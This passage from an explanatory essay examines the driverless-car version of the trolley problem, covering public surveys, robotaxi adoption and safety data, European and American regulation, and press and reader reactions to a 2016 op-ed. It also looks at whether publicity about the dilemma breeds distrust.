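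Even in forced choices, the answers depend on how researchers set up the question. In November 2021, researchers asked 406 people whether a car should swerve or continue in eight dilemmas where an emergency stop was impossible, and also let them answer "no preference". Swerving, which endangered the passengers and spared the pedestrians, received 62.5 per cent of the answers, continuing 18.6 per cent and "no preference" 18.9 per cent. A survey that offers only the first two options can therefore make opinion look firmer than it is. Participants with a limit of 15 seconds were more likely to choose swerving, but it made no significant difference whether the picture showed the view from the car, from the road or from one side.

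### The ethical opt-out

Bonnefon and colleagues argue that even agreement among philosophers on how a car should divide these risks would achieve nothing if people then refused to use the cars. They call this possibility the "ethical opt-out". They don't claim that public opinion is right or that programmers should follow it. A government might prefer to change people's minds, but it would still need to know what they find acceptable.

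This answers critics who think that surveys of ordinary people should play no part in the ethics of machines. But it holds only if people know how a car is programmed and care enough to avoid it. Driverless cars are now common enough in some American cities to give some idea of whether people do.

Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet, provided 50,000 paid rides a week in May 2024. By March 2026 it was providing 500,000, as Oh reported in *Waymo's now serving more than 500,000 paid robotaxi rides every week*. Sacra, a company research firm, put Waymo's service at about 4,000 vehicles in 14 cities and more than 500,000 trips a week on 4 November 2026. Passengers ride in these cars without choosing, or apparently asking, whose life the software would prioritize.

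Carmakers and technology companies have said little about these dilemmas. *Ethical issues in focus by the autonomous vehicles industry* (Martinho, Herber and colleagues, 2021) examined 86 documents from 29 companies with permits to test driverless cars in California. None addressed dilemmas like the trolley problem, though some alluded to concerns about extreme situations. The paper also reviewed 238 academic articles, more than half of which mentioned the trolley problem. Companies write such documents for investors, customers and regulators, so the omission doesn't prove that engineers ignore the subject.

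The safety record so far supports the op-ed's premise that driverless cars can prevent injuries. Technology Magazine's *Waymo Targets One Million Weekly Autonomous Trips by 2026* reports that Waymo's cars have less than half the injury-crash rate of human drivers. An investor quoted in Waymo's funding announcement (2026) also cites significantly fewer crashes with serious injuries, though investors have a financial interest in making that claim.

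Deaths are harder to compare because so few would be expected. Waymo's cars had driven 171 million miles by the end of 2025. Human drivers would average about two deaths over that distance, at the American rate of roughly 1.2 per 100 million miles. If forced choices between lives come up once in a billion miles, Waymo's cars had probably not faced one by then.

### What the law requires

The main legal texts don't require a utilitarian car. Rule 9 of Germany's 2017 ethics code forbids distinctions based on personal features, such as age, in unavoidable accidents, but under the same rule, programming a car to reduce the number of injuries may be justifiable. The commission behind the code also doubted that software could replace the judgment of a responsible driver. In a passage quoted in the encyclopedia article *Trolley problem*, it wrote that courts judge such emergencies in retrospect,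 and that programmers can't readily turn those judgments into general rules in advance. Germany's 2021 law on autonomous driving requires systems to avoid and reduce harm and to put human life above property, and forbids weighing lives by personal characteristics.

The European Union's 2022 rules for approving fully automated vehicles contain the same prohibition. They also forbid giving the protection of people outside the car lower priority than the protection of those inside. This rules out a strictly self-protective car but does not require a utilitarian one. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 instead uses the safety of careful and competent human drivers as its benchmark. In the United States, the policy that replaced NHTSA's 2016 guidance dropped the section on ethics.

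These texts focus more on total harm than on who suffers it in a particular crash. Under the German code, for example, licensing automated cars is justifiable only if they are expected to cause less harm than human drivers. A self-protective car could meet that standard if it crashed rarely enough.

### Has the dilemma slowed adoption?

The spread of robotaxis doesn't test the warning about regulation, because willingness to buy fell in study six in response to a rule that these governments have not imposed. It is stronger evidence against the op-ed's broader claim about trust, since plenty of people have been comfortable enough to pay for a ride. But those riders are self-selected, and many other people still don't trust the technology.

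The known obstacles are more ordinary. Claims Journal (2026) reported in February that Waymo was trying to become more cost-effective as it expanded. According to Briefly's *Waymo Co-CEO outlines path to 1 million weekly trips in 2026*, progress can be slower where there is no regulatory framework. TechDaily's *Waymo's Robotaxi Rides Take Off* describes growing scrutiny from the public and regulators. Waymo had aimed for a million weekly rides by the end of 2026, but FutureSearch's *Waymo weekly paid rides Q4 2026* notes that the company's published figure had not changed for eight months, amid operational difficulties.

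Accidents have had a clearer effect. California suspended the permits of Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, in October 2023 after one of its cars hit and then dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had knocked into its path. General Motors gave up the robotaxi business the following year. The car dragged the pedestrian because it failed to recognise that someone was underneath it, not because it was sacrificing one person to save another.

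Gill, however, reported in *Ethical dilemmas are really important to potential adopters of autonomous vehicles* (2021) that potential users ranked such dilemmas as the most important issue to resolve. But such a ranking, like a stated intention to buy, may not predict what people do, and the surveys described earlier pointed to control and reliability instead. No good evidence has emerged that the dilemma itself delayed adoption. Such evidence would have to show people turning down a car because of how it would treat its passengers, after allowing for price, availability and fear of malfunction.

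### Hiring a ride instead of buying a car

The op-ed was about buyers, but most people who ride in fully driverless cars today are robotaxi passengers. Trying a robotaxi requires much less confidence than buying a driverless car, because a passenger pays for one trip and can go back to a human driver for the next, while a buyer commits a lot of money and may keep the car for years.

Hiring also changes the social dilemma. If one company runs all the cars in a town under a single policy, no resident can gain by individually choosing a self-protective one. The conflict could return if several companies competed for passengers and one promised to put its own customers first.

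Such a promise would be risky, because a robotaxi company needs both passengers and permission to operate. Cruise's accident put its whole fleet out of service, which doesn't usually happen when a private owner's car endangers pedestrians. A robotaxi company therefore has a commercial reason, which an individual buyer lacks, to protect people outside its cars.

A passenger who dislikes how a robotaxi is programmed can call another taxi, but a pedestrian will encounter robotaxis anyway and can object only by asking a city or state to restrict them.

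## How readers and the press responded

In November 2016 hardly anyone had ridden in a driverless car, so readers of the op-ed had to imagine one. A few of their reactions are still online. On the forum of Car Talk, an American radio show about cars, one member posted the op-ed's main passages and added that they weren't sure they wanted a programmer making life-and-death decisions for them.

The replies were divided. One member favored "saving myself and my family" and compared the situation to a lion chasing a crowd, in which everyone runs as fast as they can and hopes the lion takes the slowest. Another would accept the risk to themselves to protect someone else's life. A third thought buyers wanted "Me First", expected carmakers to face lawsuits whatever they chose, and predicted that "Questions like these WILL slow the adoption of this technology".

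Another reader asked whether a supporter of minimising casualties would really want their car to hit a concrete abutment at 50 miles an hour to avoid a drunk who had stepped into the road. Someone replied that this would be fine, since the person in the car would probably be drunk too. The question was still a good one because it raised the issue of blame, which a simple count of casualties leaves out.

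In one reply, a truck driver described twice steering off the road to avoid killing a motorist who had pulled out or braked in front of the truck. The first time, the truck spun harmlessly into a field. The second time, it rolled over, and the driver needed stitches and couldn't walk normally for two and a half weeks. This is one person's memory, and neither choice involved certain death, so it doesn't refute Anthony and De Freitas. But both were choices between degrees of risk, which the op-ed mentioned.

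The engineers on the system safety mailing list were less interested in whom a car should save. Paul Bennett, a systems engineer, replied to Ellims's email within an hour, saying that people could not trust such cars without better sensors, including sensors that monitor their own health. He expected a well-designed car to notice trouble early enough to avoid having to choose whom to save.

Later that day Matthew Squair replied to Ellims with a half-joking proposal for an "ethics governor", a setting that would let users choose between saving their own life, whatever the harm to others, and favouring other people. He thought this would make for an interesting conversation with the passengers. *Personal ethical settings for driverless cars and the utility paradox* later examined public attitudes to such settings in Britain and Japan. Letting owners choose would not remove the social dilemma,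 though, because each could still gain by picking the selfish setting.

These reactions all come from a handful of car enthusiasts and two engineers who chose to comment, so they can't show what Times readers in general thought.

### A question already in the news

Many readers had probably seen the dilemma before the op-ed. *Away from Trolley Problems and Toward Risk Management* (2020) notes that media coverage of ethics in automated vehicles often opens with a choice between two almost certainly fatal crashes, and cites press articles from 2015 as examples. In June of that year, four months before the preprint, the technology news site Techdirt ran *Should Your Self-Driving Car Be Programmed To Kill You* (2015). It contrasted the utilitarian answer that the car should hit a concrete wall to spare a bus with the view that some acts, such as murder, are always wrong.

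Readers also argued about the preprint when MIT Technology Review covered it that October. A discussion on the website MetaFilter, *BEEP! BEEP! MURDER!* (2015), began two days later. One commenter wrote that the car should always kill the driver first, because the person outside "did not agree to have some algorithm determine whether they live or die". The comment was marked as a favourite by 68 members. Someone replied that passengers don't consent to a crash either.

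Another member pointed out that the scenario required several failures at once, since ten people would have to reach the road without the car detecting them and the car would have to be driving with a fault it had missed or not acted on. Yet another expected governments to set the rules, partly to protect manufacturers from lawsuits. So ordinary readers had questioned the scenario's realism and raised the case for regulation a year before the op-ed.

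*Will your driverless car kill you so*, a December 2015 piece for general readers, put the reader and their daughter in a car approaching a crosswalk full of children, with sand on the road and a cliff to one side. If the car kept braking, it had a 90 per cent chance of killing at least three children. Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan's own scenarios did not include probabilities.

The Science paper brought far more coverage in June 2016. Rahwan's page about the project, *Moral Machine*, lists 33 selected press items for the paper, from outlets including the Guardian, Le Monde and the BBC World Service. The technology press soon carried the opposing view. In August, Techdirt's *Engineers Say If Automated Cars Experience 'The Trolley Problem,' They've Already Screwed Up* (2016) described a more pressing problem: driverless cars were so cautious that other drivers rear-ended them.

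By October, President Barack Obama had discussed the op-ed's question in an interview with Wired, prompted by Joi Ito of the MIT Media Lab, where Rahwan worked. Brad Templeton, who writes about driverless cars, responded in a blog post, *Yikes*, that it had become the public's "#1 question" about the technology. He had just seen another speaker get it as the second question from an audience and say he had won a bet with himself about how soon somebody would ask.

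The Moral Machine then let people answer the question themselves. By the time of their 2017 commentary, Shariff and colleagues had collected over 30 million decisions from more than 3 million people. The total later approached 40 million decisions, from more than 200 countries. Few academic surveys have reached so many people, although visitors chose to take part and so didn't represent the public. The results appeared in Nature in 2018 and brought another round of coverage, including articles in the New Yorker, the Economist and Der Spiegel.

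### What the op-ed itself added

The op-ed's own contribution is hard to isolate because there was so much attention before and after it. The Association for Psychological Science reposted the opening of the op-ed, but it had done the same for the New York Times news report in June. Rahwan's list of coverage includes two untitled Times items, one of which may be the op-ed.

Later critics tend to criticize the authors' other work. The roboticist Rodney Brooks, for example, complained of "a cottage industry of academics and journalists" who ask whether people will trust cars to make moral decisions. In *Unexpected consequences of self driving cars*, he asks readers how often they have had to choose which group of people to drive into, and concludes that the problem is "both non existant and irrelevant". He is criticizing the Moral Machine and an article in Newsweek. Philosophers and psychologists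 who object to the research likewise cite the Science paper or the website.

The op-ed started the two online discussions described above, and its link must have sent some readers to the Moral Machine, though how many is unknown. It could also have influenced people who never wrote about it. But there is no good reason to credit it with the public's interest in the dilemma, which was already strong enough a month earlier that a president was discussing it.

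### Does publicity breed distrust?

Some critics think this attention did harm. Templeton made an early version of the argument in October 2016, asking people who write about these dilemmas to emphasise how rare and artificial they are instead of feeding the public's fears. He also worried that once a government suggests manufacturers should solve the problem, they can't safely ignore it and may have to build abilities a car doesn't otherwise need, such as counting the people in another vehicle. Lives would be lost while they did so. Bonnefon and his co-authors had warned that frightened buyers might delay safer cars, but Templeton argued that the demand for an answer would cause a delay even if buyers weren't frightened.

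In their 2019 article for the news site Axios, Anthony and De Freitas offered a reasonable guess that coverage of the experiments "may be contributing to public distrust" by suggesting that cars really could face such choices and by exaggerating how much their developers' ethics would influence them.

The philosophers Furey and Hill (2020) make a much stronger claim in *MIT's moral machine project is a psychological roadblock to self-driving cars*. They argue that the project is largely responsible for the social dilemma because it shows people only cases that make saving the greater number look right, which persuades them that the moral car and the car they want to buy are different.

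Furey and Hill offer other cases to show that morality isn't only about saving the most lives. Most people think it wrong to push a large man in front of a trolley to save five others, and most would allow a parent to let a trolley hit five strangers rather than divert it onto the parent's own four children. In a third case, a driverless car that can't stop must hit either a passenger who is wearing a seat belt or one who isn't. Hitting the one with the seat belt might save a life, because that passenger is more likely to survive, but it would penalise someone for being careful. They conclude that a morally programmed car would not coldly maximise the number of lives saved, and that the public would accept such a car. They argue that the project hides this, which creates needless resistance to driverless cars and so leads to deaths.

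The examples show that minimising casualties is a poor summary of what most people believe about morality, but not that the conflict disappears. It may be permissible for parents to save their own children, but that doesn't settle whether a manufacturer should sell a car that always puts its passengers first. In the third Science survey, the gap between approving and buying appeared even when people pictured a relative in the car. The Moral Machine also involved more than the number of casualties, since some of its pedestrians were crossing against the signal.

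The claim about causes also doesn't fit the dates. The Science surveys ended seven months before the Moral Machine opened, so the website can't have produced the gap they measured. Furey and Hill could reply that the survey scenarios had the same narrow focus. That may be true, but the gap would then result from how researchers ask the question rather than from publicity.

Furey and Hill consider a related objection, that people had been discussing the ethics of driverless cars since at least 2012. They answer that attention "skyrocketed" around the time the Moral Machine project began, and that the project was the top Google result on the subject. This is evidence that people noticed the project, but not that they trusted driverless cars less afterwards.

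### The authors' case for openness

Shariff and colleagues took the opposite view in 2017, arguing that the public would have to trust driverless cars and that earning this trust meant addressing the dilemmas and buyers' fear of being sacrificed. They cited a survey in which 78 per cent of Americans said they would be afraid to ride in a driverless car and only 19 per cent said they would trust one.

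They advised making owners feel both safe and virtuous. Besides stressing the overall reduction in risk, manufacturers could let buyers take credit for making the roads safer for everyone. They took the Toyota Prius as an example to follow, because its distinctive shape lets owners show that they care about the environment.

The same commentary contains the best psychological argument for the other side. Shariff and colleagues note that every major news organisation covered the first death involving Tesla's Autopilot, in May 2016, while none of the year's roughly 40,000 other American road deaths received that attention. They expected such coverage to exaggerate the danger, because people judge a risk to be greater when examples come easily to mind or provoke strong emotion. But stories about a hypothetical car programmed to kill its owner are also vivid and easy to remember, so they might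 frighten people away from driverless cars as reports of real crashes can.

The best defence of the op-ed is that audiences were already asking about the dilemma by 2016, so its writers could no longer avoid it. That justifies answering the question, but not necessarily presenting it in its starkest form to millions of people.

Researchers could test the publicity objection by randomly giving some people an article about the dilemma and others an ordinary article about driverless cars, then comparing how willing each group was to ride in one. No such experiment seems to have settled the matter, but in a similar study from 2018, Anania and colleagues found that people who saw positive headlines about driverless cars were more willing to ride in them than people who saw negative ones. So news coverage can affect what people say they would do, at least for a short time.

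Hurst and Sintov (2022) ran four studies with 3,937 people in total for *Trusting autonomous vehicles as moral agents improves related policy support*. Messages that made autonomous vehicles seem to have more integrity increased people's intention to adopt them and their support for related policies. Open discussion of a car's ethics might therefore build trust or damage it, depending on what people hear.

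In a survey by Gill, potential users ranked the dilemmas as the most important issue to resolve. According to Research Outreach, the 1,006 participants divided 100 points among ten ethical, legal and technical issues. The survey can't show why the dilemmas ranked first. Participants may have cared about them all along, learned to care from the press, or reacted to seeing them on the list.

### Ethics in later news coverage

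Furey and Hill also wrote that almost all popular interest in driverless cars focused on trolley-style dilemmas. Two analyses of news articles give some idea of how the press has treated ethics since the op-ed, though neither counted articles about the dilemma itself.

Researchers collected 359 articles about autonomous driving from five German newspapers and news sites between May 2017 and October 2018. They classified each article by its main topic and compared its number of optimistic arguments (about opportunities and things that would help the technology) with its number of pessimistic ones (about risks and obstacles). The articles were optimistic overall, but those on ethics and safety were significantly more pessimistic than those on technology and progress. Most headlines were neutral, and the rest tended to be negative even though the articles leaned positive. Headlines became more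 negative in the two weeks after an accident.

This only partly fits the publicity objection. Articles about ethics may be gloomier because journalists write about ethics when something seems wrong, and the researchers didn't ask any readers how the articles affected them.

In the second and much larger analysis, *Autonomous Vehicles. A media coverage analysis*, Damjanovski, Caielli and Reitis-Münstermann (2026) collected 2,921 articles from 2024 and 2025, published by 581 popular online news outlets in the European Union's 27 countries. They searched headlines and opening lines for keywords in all the EU's official languages, and used machine-learning software to identify the angle, or "frame", of the coverage from a list of 14. The most common frame was technological capacity and resources, at 20 per cent, followed by security and defence at 13.2 per cent. Morality made up 0.2 per cent,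 or about six articles if the figure is a share of the whole collection. Coverage peaked on 11 October 2024, when most of it was about Tesla's Cybercab, a planned robotaxi.

These results don't show that the press became less concerned with ethics between 2018 and 2025. The German researchers measured how pessimistic the ethics articles were, while Damjanovski and colleagues measured how common a moral angle was. Ethics articles could have been both rare and pessimistic throughout. The categories also differ. A German researcher might classify an article about whether cars protect pedestrians as ethics, while the software in the European study might classify it as health and safety. Even without those problems, five German outlets couldn't serve as a baseline for hundreds of outlets across Europe.

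The European figure suggests that moral questions are now a very small part of the news about driverless cars there. The comparison with the trolley problem has lasted better among researchers. *'That's just weird'* (Milford, Elger and Shaw, November 2025) reported interviews with 46 experts about the difference between a human and a driverless car "deciding to kill". The experts felt that humans would ultimately be responsible for how the cars behaved in a collision, and that a car's decisions lacked human qualities such as "gut feelings, emotions, or intuition".
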